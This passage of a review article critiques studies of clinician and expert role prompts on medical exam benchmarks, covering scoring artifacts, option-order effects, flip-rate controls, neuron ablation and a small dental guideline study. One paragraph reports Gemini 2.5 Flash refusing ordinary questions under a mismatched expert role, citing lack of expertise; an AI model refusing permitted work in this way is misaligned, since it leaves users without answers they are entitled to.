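Each program marks two answers as right, but they mark different pairs, and the reader marks four as right. The fifth reply is a refusal. If the scorer counts refusals as wrong, a role that makes the model more willing to answer will seem to improve its medical knowledge, and one that makes it more careful will seem to reduce it. Experimenters should report refusals separately because they can matter to patients.

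Such failures can be large enough to decide an experiment. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, tested models on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions and on open-ended versions of the same questions, for which a second model judged the answers. They also ran each format with a prompt asking for a chain of thought. Some of the average scores, in percent, were:

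| Model | Multiple choice: plain → chain of thought | Open-ended: plain → chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4 → 31.2 | 43.2 → 43.4 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 27.6 → 3.8 | 31.0 → 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2 → 35.4 | 46.1 → 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 → 58.1 | 49.2 → 48.1 |

Judging by multiple choice alone, chain of thought seems to greatly improve Qwen's score and greatly lower OpenThinker3's, but it had almost no effect on either model's score on the open-ended questions. OpenThinker3's 3.8% on multiple choice is also well below what guessing would earn, which suggests that its answers were unreadable rather than that it lacked the knowledge.

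Strict scoring can also create differences between prompts that mean the same thing. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models general test questions with 12 rewordings of the instructions. Under a fixed scoring rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on one science exam ranged from 25% to 90% across the rewordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged Gemma-2's answers, the standard deviation was half a point. People then marked a sample of answers from six test sets, and for 73% of the questions all 12 rewordings earned the same mark. Average accuracy therefore barely depended on the wording, although marks on the remaining questions did change.

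### A physician role in five small models

In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five models that run on an ordinary computer. Each model answered 200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, in five prompt styles. The direct style gave the bare question and asked for only the letter. The roleplay style began "You are a physician taking a medical licensing exam" and ended "Your answer (A, B, C, or D):". On MedQA, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored 48.0% in the direct style and 26.5% in the roleplay style, which is barely above guessing. The difference, 96 correct answers against 53, is too large to be due to chance.

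Hariprasad capped every reply at ten tokens, recorded the first standalone letter, and marked a reply without one as UNKNOWN. Across all five prompt styles, 10.5% of Phi-3 Mini's MedQA replies were UNKNOWN, or about 105 of 1,000. If these were spread evenly, with 21 in each style, they explain none of the fall in accuracy from the direct style to the roleplay style. They explain all of it if the roleplay style had 43 more than the direct style, all on questions the model would otherwise have got right. The published totals are consistent with both cases and anything in between. Hariprasad has released the scored answers, so counting the UNKNOWN replies in each style could show how much of the fall they explain.

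Format probably explains part of the drop with roleplay. Roleplay was the only style that did not ask for the letter alone, and in the printed examples two models began their replies to it with "The correct answer is", which uses up several of the ten tokens before any letter appears. The study's "formal" style also assigned an identity ("You are a medical expert") but did ask for only the letter, and Phi-3 Mini scored 44.5% with it. Accuracy therefore fell 3.5 points with one medical identity and 21.5 with the other, so it is hard to attribute the larger drop to the identity itself. But format can't be the full explanation either, because in one printed example Phi-3 Mini's roleplay reply is readable and names the wrong blood vessel.

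Hariprasad reports that roleplay prompts lowered accuracy for every model on every dataset, and concludes that healthcare applications should avoid them. However, Llama 3.2 on PubMedQA is an exception in the paper's own figures. The evidence supports a narrower warning against using the tested prompt with small models and a ten-token limit.

The study also measures consistency, which is the share of the five styles that produced a question's most common answer:

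C = (number of styles giving the most common answer) / 5

Answers of A, B, B, B, A give C = 0.6. When C is 1, the style made no difference, and the model was either right five times or wrong five times. Consistency is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. Google's Gemma 2 had the highest average consistency, 0.845 to 0.888 depending on the dataset, and the lowest accuracy of the four models trained to follow instructions, 33.0% to 43.5%. It gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of the 200 MedQA questions. One of those questions described a woman whose chest pain came on at rest and woke her at night, a pattern that suggests spasm of the coronary arteries. Gemma 2 chose propranolol every time, but the correct answer was a nitrate. Llama 3.2 was less consistent (0.774 to 0.807) but more accurate (49.0% to 65.0%).

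Consistency scores also depend on how unreadable replies are counted, since five of them could be scored as perfect agreement or as no agreement. Meditron-7B, which had extra training on medical text but no training in following instructions, gave no readable answer to 99.0% of the PubMedQA prompts. Its consistency on PubMedQA was 0.010, so Hariprasad must have counted unreadable replies as disagreement.

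### Three scores for one medical model

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested the smaller version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. It got 47.6% right when the prompt asked for just a letter and 41.9% when the prompt asked it to think step by step first. The step-by-step instruction has no medical content, but answers to a procedure prompt would be scored the same way. When the researchers ignored the written reply and took whichever of the four letters had the highest probability as the next token, the model got 51.8% right.

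Chain of thought changed whether the answer was right on 1,262 questions, or 30% of them. It turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, a net loss of 238 questions, or 5.7 points. Another 1,511 questions were answered correctly with both prompts, and 1,410 incorrectly with both. These counts imply accuracies of 54.1% without chain of thought and 48.4% with it, each about 6.5 points above the headline figure for the same prompt. The gap between the prompts is the same in both sets of figures, but the two sets cannot both come from one scoring of the same replies.

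Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the loss to overthinking. When asked about acute gout, for example, the model identified colchicine as the treatment for flares, then weighed side effects and chose allopurinol, which the paper describes as contraindicated during an attack. They reject unreadable answers as the cause because only 1.4% of direct replies and 2.1% of chain-of-thought replies were unreadable.

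That comparison misses replies for which the scorer recorded a valid letter that wasn't the model's answer. The scorer took the first valid letter in each reply, and replies were limited to 256 tokens. In one printed example, a baby has curd-like white patches in the mouth, and the correct answer is candidiasis (D). The reply starts with "A) Tuberculosis", explains that this is rare in children, moves on to option B, and hits the limit. The scorer recorded A, even though the reply had argued against it. Across all questions, A made up 45.9% of recorded answers under direct prompting and 52.3% under chain of thought. Misread lists of options would produce such a rise, but so would a real preference for A. Repeating the test with a higher token limit and a fixed final line, such as "Final answer: D", would show how much of the loss remains.

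The 51.8% from option probabilities also needs careful interpretation. The researchers take it as evidence that the model has knowledge that its written answers don't show. But they generated the direct answers at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. A reply that begins with an option letter should therefore begin with the most probable one, so the 4.2-point gap must come from replies that begin some other way or from another difference between the set-ups. Hua and colleagues also count option probabilities among the rigid methods that exaggerate the effect of wording, and the 25-to-90% range for Gemma-2 came from this method. The method avoids unreadable replies, but it cannot score reasoning that the model has yet to write.

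### Moving the right answer

Sadanandan and Behzadan also kept the direct prompt and changed only the order of the options:

| Change to the options | Accuracy (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | – |
| Random shuffle | 27.3 | 57.8 |
| All moved by one place | 20.2 | 72.9 |
| All moved by two places | 21.9 | 69.7 |
| Only wrong options swapped | 47.6 | 36.1 |

On average, 59.1% of answers changed. The researchers conclude that the model's answers depend more on an option's position than on its content. They give an example where the model answered B both before and after the correct option moved from B to A.

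The accuracies suggest that scoring may have inflated this result. Two of them are below the 25% expected from guessing, which a preference for certain positions would not easily produce. They would be this low if the model ignored position completely and the scorer didn't update the answer key. After every option moved, all the correct answers would count as wrong, and about a third of the wrong ones would match the old correct letter and count as right. Accuracy would then be 52.4 / 3 ≈ 17.5%, close to the reported 20.2% and 21.9%. Swapping only the wrong options would leave accuracy at exactly 47.6%, as it did. In a separate test on 1,000 questions, the researchers did translate the letters back to the original options, and accuracy averaged 45.1% over four orders, with 70% agreement between them. This doesn't prove a scoring error, but the 59.1% is best treated as an upper limit until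 someone rechecks it.

A preference for a position can still distort a comparison of prompts. In MedMCQA, A is the correct answer 32.2% of the time. If a clinician prompt turned 100 random guesses on that test into 100 answers of A, the model would gain about seven correct answers. On a four-option test where A is correct 15% of the time, it would lose ten. The prompt would not have changed the model's medical knowledge in either case. An effect measured on generated text with one option order therefore mixes changes in knowledge, format and position preference. Experimenters can remove most of the effect of position by running both prompts on several option orders for each question, translating each letter back to its option, and averaging the results. Taking a majority vote over the four orders raised MedGemma's accuracy from the 45.1% average to 49.0%.

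### What a flip rate has to beat

If a role prompt changes 14% of a model's answers, some of them would probably have changed anyway, as Kassis showed by rerunning a single prompt.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, did not reproduce their own assessments when given the same prompt again. A steady average score can hide such changes in individual answers. In *LiveClin* (2026), a test built from clinical cases, GPT-5 scored 35.5%, 35.4% and 35.6% in three runs, but those scores don't show whether it solved the same cases each time. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends locking the model version and fixing the sampling settings to limit variation between runs.

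Rerunning the same prompt is too lenient a check, however, because harmless rewording usually changes more answers. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times at temperature 0 on 150 tasks that required calling software tools. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed result at least once. They then made trivial edits, such as removing extra spaces or putting neutral labels around the request. Each model's accuracy stayed within about two points, but the edits changed which tasks it passed. The typical variation between two wordings was 11 to 58 times the variation between reruns.

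*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how adding a control can overturn an apparent finding of gender bias in answers to medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 MedQA questions where gender should not matter changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. Rewording one sentence instead, with the same share of tokens changed and the meaning kept, changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For a larger model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

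A re-examination of an earlier study of triage questions, such as whether a patient could manage at home, covered 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Fourteen produced more change than repeated sampling of the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 produced no more change than rewording the prompt. The flip rate on the home-care question also rose with the amount of rewording, from 6% when 5% of tokens were reworded to 14% when 60% were.

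For a clinician prompt, the useful quantity is the excess:

excess flip rate = flip rate with the clinician prompt − flip rate with a harmless change of the same size

Both rates must come from the same model, because models vary widely in their sensitivity to wording. In *PSF-Med* (2026), harmless rewording of questions about medical images flipped 8% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. Yang and colleagues add that a rewording may shift the clinical meaning slightly, which would make the test too strict, so a prompt that fails to beat the control may still have an effect of its own. Flip rates also miss changes in confidence. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same. Where the model's provider reveals these probabilities, comparing them detects smaller effects.

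### Tests with little room left

A test hides improvement when models already answer nearly every question correctly, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Two of the models in the first section's table scored 94.7% on MedQA, whose test set has 1,273 questions, leaving about 67 wrong answers. If a clinician prompt corrects one wrong answer in five and spoils none, a model that starts at 50% gains ten points, but one that starts at 94.7% gains only 1.1, or about 13 questions. If 5% of pairs are discordant, detecting a gain that small takes about 3,500 questions by the previous section's formula, nearly three times as many as the test set has. The stronger model's score has far more room to fall, since spoiling one right answer in five would lower it by 19 points. A null result on MedQA is therefore much better evidence that a prompt does little damage than that it brings no benefit.

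Stricter scoring can restore some room for improvement without new questions. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned existing exam questions into seven formats. The changes included moving the correct option to D, replacing the option letters with Roman numerals, asking for the wrong options instead, and removing the options. GPT-5-mini scored above 80% in six of the seven formats, but it answered only 58.0% of the questions correctly in all seven. A clinician prompt that made the model more consistent across formats could raise that 58.0% while barely changing the scores on individual formats.

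The stricter measure can also give a model a low score because it failed in a single format. MedGemma's smaller version scored 5.9% in one format, so it could not score higher than that on all seven together, however well it did in the other six. Its combined score was 3.3%. Cocchieri and colleagues also found that some models could answer more than half of the questions correctly with the question itself hidden, by using patterns in the options. A clinician prompt is unlikely to help much with a case that the model can answer without reading.

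### Fifty replies without a letter

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a baseline prompt, every reply is readable, and 800 are right. With a role prompt it reaches the same conclusion on every question, but 50 replies name the diagnosis or treatment in words and give no letter. The baseline accuracy is 80.0%. The accuracy under the role prompt depends on how the scorer treats the 50 replies and on which questions they answer:

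| Treatment of the 50 replies | If 40 of them are right | If they answer harder questions and 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Leave out | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| Read the answer from the words | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Counting the replies as wrong makes the role seem to lower the model's medical knowledge by two to four points. Leaving them out works if they answer typical questions, but makes the role look helpful if they answer harder ones. Dropping the same 50 questions from the baseline too would fix this, since both prompts would then score 82.1%. A paired significance test would not reveal the scoring mistake. The role prompt has 40 losses and no wins, so the p-value is about 2 in a trillion. That makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but a faulty scorer could still have produced the difference.

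## What naming a medical role changes

The shortest clinician prompts only name a role, as in "You are an expert doctor." Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Playing Pretend* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended role prompts in their guides. In most experiments with exam questions, naming a role barely changes accuracy, and in a few it lowers accuracy. The most favourable medical result comes from 28 dentistry questions, and a later review misreported it.

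### The early case for roles

Users began giving ChatGPT roles soon after its release, and a popular prompting guide posted on Reddit in June 2023 included the template "Act as a {role}". Researchers then took up the practice, and *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to try to improve performance on tasks from arithmetic and programming to factual questions. The roles included a medical doctor, a software developer and a coin, which was used for questions about coin flips. Some papers reported gains, but the controls were often weak. Fifteen of the 21 tested only OpenAI models, often without naming the version, and several never ran the same questions without a role.

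Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, ran a much larger test that did include a baseline with no role. They tested 162 roles, 112 of them occupations, on openly available models from four families, using 2,410 MMLU questions on subjects including medicine, law and mathematics. No role significantly improved accuracy over the baseline, and some significantly reduced it. Roles from the question's field did slightly better than other roles.

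Zheng and colleagues also found that using the correct answers to choose the best role for each question would raise accuracy substantially. Luck alone would produce the same result, so the gain doesn't show that each question has a right role. If each role had a 2% chance of turning a given wrong answer into a right one, regardless of what the role means, the chance that at least one of 162 roles would do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁶² ≈ 96%. Programs designed to predict the best role in advance often did no better than picking one at random.

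### Seven doctors and a random sentence

In October 2025, Liang and colleagues ran a similar test on medical exams, with seven roles ranging from medical student to surgeon. GPT-4o wrote the role texts, which added some background or guidance on behaviour to the name of the role. The baseline prompt asked for "the most appropriate answer to the following medical question". A control prompt replaced the role with a random sentence.

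Liang and colleagues tested six models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,273 questions from MedQA, 4,183 from MedMCQA and 1,083 from the medical parts of MMLU. On MedQA and MedMCQA, accuracy with a role was within two points of accuracy with the baseline or the random sentence, and on MMLU it was almost the same. Most of the differences were not significant by Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two prompts. Kassis's one-sentence roles also made little difference on medical questions. The large losses that Hariprasad found in small models are the exception, and the answer format probably explains part of them.

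For three of the models, the paper lists MedQA accuracy under each role, in percent:

| Role | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 72.3 | 80.2 | 89.4 |
| Resident | 70.5 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| Expert doctor | 70.7 | 78.2 | 89.8 |
| American doctor | 71.4 | 81.1 | 89.6 |
| China doctor | 70.5 | 80.7 | 88.8 |
| Emergency doctor | 70.5 | 78.2 | 88.9 |
| Surgeon | 70.1 | 79.4 | 88.8 |

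The expert doctor role scored higher than the medical student role only with DeepSeek-R1, by half a point. It scored 1.6 points lower with Qwen and 2.0 points lower with GPT-4o. If roles made models more expert, the expert doctor role should generally score higher.

These results are good evidence against a large benefit, but a small one could have gone undetected. If about 9% of answer pairs were discordant, as in Kassis's comparison of a long profile with a baseline, MedQA is large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.4 points and MedMCQA one of about 1.3. Some gaps between roles may not be noise. GPT-4o answered 37 more questions correctly as an American doctor than as an expert doctor. With 9% of answer pairs discordant, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even as the largest among the 21 possible pairs of roles. The paper did not test this gap, because its tests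 between individual roles covered only the three smaller Qwen models. A real difference would be surprising, though, since being American should not help more than being an expert.

### Switching off the neurons that respond to a role

Liang and colleagues also looked inside the three smaller Qwen models for signs that naming different types of doctor in the prompt changes the models' internal processing. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. The paper treats each position in that list as a neuron.

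To find the neurons that respond to a role, the researchers ran the same question with and without the role and averaged each neuron's activity over all the tokens. For layer l, with h as the hidden state, the difference was

Δ_l = | mean(h_l with role) − mean(h_l without role) |

The researchers averaged Δ_l over the neurons in each layer to get a sensitivity score for that layer. They then chose the four highest-scoring layers and, within each, the 5% of neurons that had changed most.

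They then set those neurons' values to zero while the model answered the exam questions, a procedure called ablation. For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. If the original neurons matter to the answers, ablating them should reduce accuracy more than ablating random ones.

In the next test, the researchers switched off the neurons they had found for one role while the model answered as another. For example, they switched off the medical student's neurons while the model answered as a resident. If each role had its own circuit, the model should perform worse as a resident without the resident's neurons than without the student's.

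In the 32-billion-parameter model, switching off a role's own neurons lowered the MedQA score by 5.1 points for the resident, 6.0 for the medical student and 4.6 for the China doctor. The differences between roles were not significant. Swapping the student's and the resident's neurons also made no significant difference (p = 0.317 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.362 in the 32-billion one).

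Finally, the researchers compared whole layers. They averaged each layer's hidden state over the tokens, rescaled it to resemble a probability distribution, and measured how far the version with a role (P) was from the version without one (Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when P and Q are identical. The role made a difference mainly in the early and middle layers. In one model, the effect was concentrated in layers 1 to 25 and had faded after layer 35. The hidden states were also very similar across doctor roles of different seniority, with similarity scores between 0.96 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match.

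Liang and colleagues conclude that role prompts change a model's language style but not its reasoning. The ablation results can't support this conclusion until a discrepancy between the paper's table and text is resolved. The table of accuracy drops at different ablation strengths lists 0.460, a loss of 46 points, for MedQA with four layers and 5% of neurons, while the text gives losses of about 5 points at the same setting.

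The table's numbers are hard to read as drops in accuracy. The largest, 0.757 on medical MMLU, would leave even a model that started at 100% with 24.3%, slightly below guessing. The numbers can't be the remaining accuracy either, because they are highest under the heaviest ablation. The decimal points may be misplaced, since 0.460 would then be 0.046, exactly the China doctor's loss, but the text repeats two of the table's other large values as drops. The table may also describe a different model. Liang and colleagues say that stronger ablation consistently did more damage, but at 3% or 5% of neurons, ablating six layers caused a smaller drop than ablating four on all three exams.

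Whether the test is informative depends on which of the two readings is correct. A loss of 46 points would leave most of these models roughly at the level of guessing on MedQA, and every role would look the same because the models could no longer answer medical questions. If the loss was about 5 points, the similarity between roles is meaningful, although the 1.4-point spread is still about 18 questions.

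### Is it only style?

The internal tests mostly compare medical roles with one another. The role texts all describe someone with medical training, so the neurons that respond to "resident" and to "medical student" may be largely the same. If so, swapping one set for the other would necessarily change little. A small change supports the claim that the model has no separate circuit for residents, but it doesn't show whether naming a doctor differs from naming no role at all, which is what a user who types "You are a doctor" wants to know.

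Similar average activity does not prove identical computation either. If a neuron has the value 1 on "tearing" and 0 on "pain" under one prompt, and the reverse under another, its average is 0.5 both times. Most of the averaged tokens also come from the question, which is the same under every prompt, so the averages are closer together. The answer depends on the hidden state when the model writes its letter, and a small difference there can change B to A.

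The random sentence in the accuracy test is also too short to match a role text that includes background and guidance. A medical identity might raise accuracy by a point while the longer prompt lowers it by the same amount, so the role text would appear to have no effect. The paper does not report flip rates, which might have revealed such changes.

The study provides no direct evidence for one part of its conclusion, that roles change style, because its experiments score option letters and internal activity, not wording. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* is better suited to testing this claim. It compares open-ended answers written with no role, a generic expert role and more specific roles. A second model, which is not told which prompt produced each answer, gives separate scores for accuracy, depth, relevance, safety, clarity and currency.

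Earlier evidence suggests that assigning a role affects a model's answers more than rewording the prompt does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases on all five question sets. But many personas differed from each other far more than a resident differs from a surgeon, and some questions were about beliefs and values.

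### Experts, toddlers and refusals

Roles without any expertise are a sharper test of whether an identity can change the substance of a model's answers. Basil and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave six models both expert and non-expert roles. One prompt described a world-class expert in a named field, another a layperson with no special training, and another "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese." The questions were general rather than medical, with 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry from GPQA Diamond and 300 on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

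On GPQA, no expert role significantly improved any model. The only significant gain came from a prompt to be a confused young child, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points. With dozens of comparisons, this gain is more plausibly due to chance or a quirk of that model than to the role itself. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles produced no significant gain in five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses across all the prompts tested.

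Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. All five expert roles raised its MMLU-Pro score, and the engineering expert raised it by 8.9 points. The questions covered three fields, so most of them fell outside any one expert's field. Something the expert prompts shared must therefore have helped, perhaps the request for a world-class answer, rather than knowledge of engineering.

Asking a model to play someone who knows little often did lower its accuracy. On GPQA, o4-mini did worse as a toddler, a young child and a layperson, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an identity can change only style. A role can lead a model to leave out knowledge it has but can't supply knowledge it lacks, so if a model already answers exam questions as well as it can, only the less knowledgeable roles will change its accuracy. All seven roles that Liang and colleagues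 tested had medical training, so their experiment could not have revealed this difference.

The baseline may also have reduced the measured effect of expert roles. Every condition used a system prompt calling the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured the effect of adding an expert role to a prompt that already praised the model.

Basil and colleagues also varied how well the expert suited the question. For a physics question, the prompt might tell the model to answer as a physicist, a mathematician or an economist. Matching the expert to the field did not significantly improve scores on GPQA. With a mismatched expert, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, and its refusals usually cited a lack of relevant expertise. If a scorer counts refusals as errors, that rate would lower a score of 70% to about 40%.

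Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a later summary for business readers, describes personas as shaping "style, not substance". It gives the example of a compliance officer and a sales executive, who would flag different risks. In medicine, the risks an answer mentions are part of its substance, and a test that scores only factual questions would not detect a change in them.

### Longer personas and lower scores

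Some researchers find that expert roles reduce accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested personas of three lengths on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona. It fell to 68.0% with the shortest, a label of about five tokens such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with the longest, a description of about 150 tokens. These drops amount to about 500 and 740 fewer correct answers.

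Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts from its initial training. In support, they report that models tuned more heavily to obey system prompts lost more accuracy. They also found that personas helped on tasks that depend mainly on following instructions. A "safety monitor" persona raised one model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. A science persona improved the scores for written science answers, which the researchers attribute to a layout that the grading model scored higher. The instruction-following explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only six models, and the researchers did not examine the models' internals for such a mode.

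The comparison of short and long personas also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because each long persona adds its own advice. The long mathematician persona, for example, includes instructions to double-check every operation and watch for sign errors. The 1.7-point difference between the shortest and longest versions could come from the extra tokens, the advice, or both. A 150-token text about office supplies, like Huang's control, would help to separate the two effects.

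None of the twelve personas was a doctor. For the group of MMLU subjects that includes health, and for the social sciences, Hu and colleagues used a "helpful assistant" persona as a stand-in for an expert. The breakdown by subject, in percent correct, shows how much this matters:

| Subject group | Persona | Qwen2.5-7B: without → with | Llama-3.1-8B: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Science expert | 68.3 → 68.3 | 58.9 → 45.1 |
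| Humanities | Humanities scholar | 63.6 → 63.6 | 65.1 → 50.6 |
| Social sciences | Helpful assistant | 82.7 → 78.1 | 77.3 → 21.8 |
| Other, including health | Helpful assistant | 76.4 → 70.7 | 74.2 → 68.0 |

For Qwen, the two expert personas changed nothing, and the whole loss came from the "helpful assistant" persona. Qwen's baseline already included its default system prompt, which also calls it a helpful assistant. Because that persona gave Qwen the same identity as the baseline, the loss must have come from something else in the prompt's text or format.

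Llama lost accuracy with the real experts too. But its score of 21.8% in the social sciences is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the answer format rather than with memory. Hu and colleagues scored these questions by comparing the probabilities of the four letters after five worked examples, instead of letting the models write answers. Hua and colleagues found that this kind of scoring can exaggerate the effects of wording.

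*Principled Personas* tested the same two models and had them write out their answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave these and seven other models 21,575 questions in 27 subjects and types of task, including 818 questions on health with the role "You are an expert in health." Expert roles had a positive or non-significant effect in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Roles matched closely to each question's field brought small average gains, while general ones brought no significant gains. Llama's collapse under Hu and colleagues' personas is therefore unlikely to be its usual response to an expert role.

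### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested details that should not matter. They told the models "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", using twelve names and six colours. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Depending on the model, these details significantly lowered accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

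These figures describe the worst name or colour in each group, and the worst of twelve will usually look bad even if names only add noise. Suppose a test has 800 questions and each name changes whether the answer is right on 10% of them, at random. Accuracy with a name would then typically differ from the baseline by about 1.1 points, and the worst of the twelve would be almost two points below it. Noise could therefore explain many of the small drops, but not a 30-point drop. In a regression across types of persona, names and colours also significantly lowered accuracy.

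Role prompts often add personal details to the profession, as in "You are Dr Elena Marsh, a physician with 20 years of experience who loves teaching." If accuracy falls, the cause may be these details rather than the profession. An irrelevant personal detail in place of the role is a good extra control, because it has the same grammar and is about the same length.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes and having them revise an answer written without a persona. Both methods reduced sensitivity to names and colours in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, but generally lowered the performance of the smaller models.

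### An experienced dentist

Expert roles look much more helpful in dentistry. The systematic review *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models…* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reports that a brief expert persona raised accuracy on a dental guideline from 83.6% to 90.0% across seven leading models. That would be a larger gain than any expert role produced on the medical exams above.

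The original study, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025), tested ten models, and the 83.6% and 90.0% come from different ones. The best score without the role was DeepSeek Reasoner's 83.6%, and the best with it was Grok 3 beta's 90.0%. With the role, DeepSeek Reasoner went from 83.6% to 85.0% and Grok from 74.3% to 90.0%. The average over all ten models rose from 70.3% to 76.7%, a gain of 6.4 points that happens to equal the difference between the two best scores.

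The added prompt read, in full, "You are an experienced dentist." The questions were 28 true-or-false statements about infective endocarditis, a dangerous heart infection that can follow dental work when bacteria enter the blood. They covered which patients need antibiotics before dental work, and which drug and dose to use. A search program gave the model relevant passages from the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline, a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation. It did this both with and without the role, so access to the guideline can't explain any difference between the two conditions.

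Nine of the ten models improved and o3-mini's score fell by 2.1 points, although the paper's text says that all ten improved. The paper also describes the gains as not significant, but this is weaker evidence against the role than it sounds. The test was a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and each model completed five runs per prompt. If the test paired those runs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value was 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, so even a very large gain could not have counted as significant.

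The small number of questions is a more serious weakness. Each question is worth 3.6 points, so the average gain is equivalent to fewer than two questions. Repeating the runs shows how stable a model's answers are but adds no new questions. The ten models are not independent tests either, because the role could have pushed most of them towards the right answer on the same two or three questions. If the role changed whether a model answered correctly on 15% of questions, reliably detecting a gain of 6.4 points in that model would take nearly 290 questions.

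The same group had used the same role and statements in an earlier test without the guideline passages, which makes it possible to see whether the role's effect depends on them. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis in Dental Procedures* (Rewthamrongsris, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2024), six of seven models improved with the role, but the average gain was only 2.3 points, or about two-thirds of a question. The runs with and without the role took place 17 days apart, so changes to the models in between could have affected the comparison. Three models appear in both studies:

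| Model | Without guideline passages: no role → role | With guideline passages: no role → role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6 → 80.0 | 78.6 → 84.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0 → 71.4 | 62.9 → 70.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.9 → 78.6 | 69.3 → 79.3 |

The role added about one point without the guideline passages and six to ten points with them. The passages had lowered Claude's and Gemini's scores, and the role mostly reversed that drop. The role may therefore have helped these models use the passages, or stopped the passages from distracting them, rather than improving their knowledge of dentistry.

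The researchers counted expressions of uncertainty and refusals as wrong, so the role may have raised scores by making models more willing to commit to an answer. When an excerpt doesn't settle the question, a model may reply that the text does not say, but one told that it is an experienced dentist may be more likely to choose "true" or "false". Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 42.1% without the role, below the 50% expected from guessing, which would be surprising if it had always answered "true" or "false". Counting the uncertain replies and refusals under each prompt would show how much of the gain came from this.

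Neither study tested another short sentence as a control, such as "You are an experienced accountant" or "Your favourite colour is green", so the reference to dentistry may not have caused the gain. In a letter about the later study, *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) note that the same added sentence affected the models differently, and they ask for tests of how sensitive the models are to the prompt's wording. They also want errors separated by type, because withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve is far more dangerous than giving them to someone who doesn't need them.

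Naming a medical role could still have a real benefit on narrow guideline questions. The improvement appeared in most models in both studies, and a short role may help a model apply a supplied document even if it doesn't improve exam answers. But the dental gain comes from 28 questions with no control, which is weaker evidence than the exam results, which come from thousands of questions with at least a minimal control. A user could reasonably add the role sentence when asking a model about a guideline, since doing so takes almost no effort, but has no good reason to trust the answer more because of it.

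## What prescribing clinical reasoning steps does

A procedure prompt spells out the steps of a doctor's reasoning, which a prompt that only names a role leaves the model to work out. Most procedure prompts copy methods that doctors learn in training. Models follow the steps closely, but they usually get about as many exam questions right as they would without them. Procedures have helped more on tasks with many separate things to check.

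### Five ways to diagnose one patient

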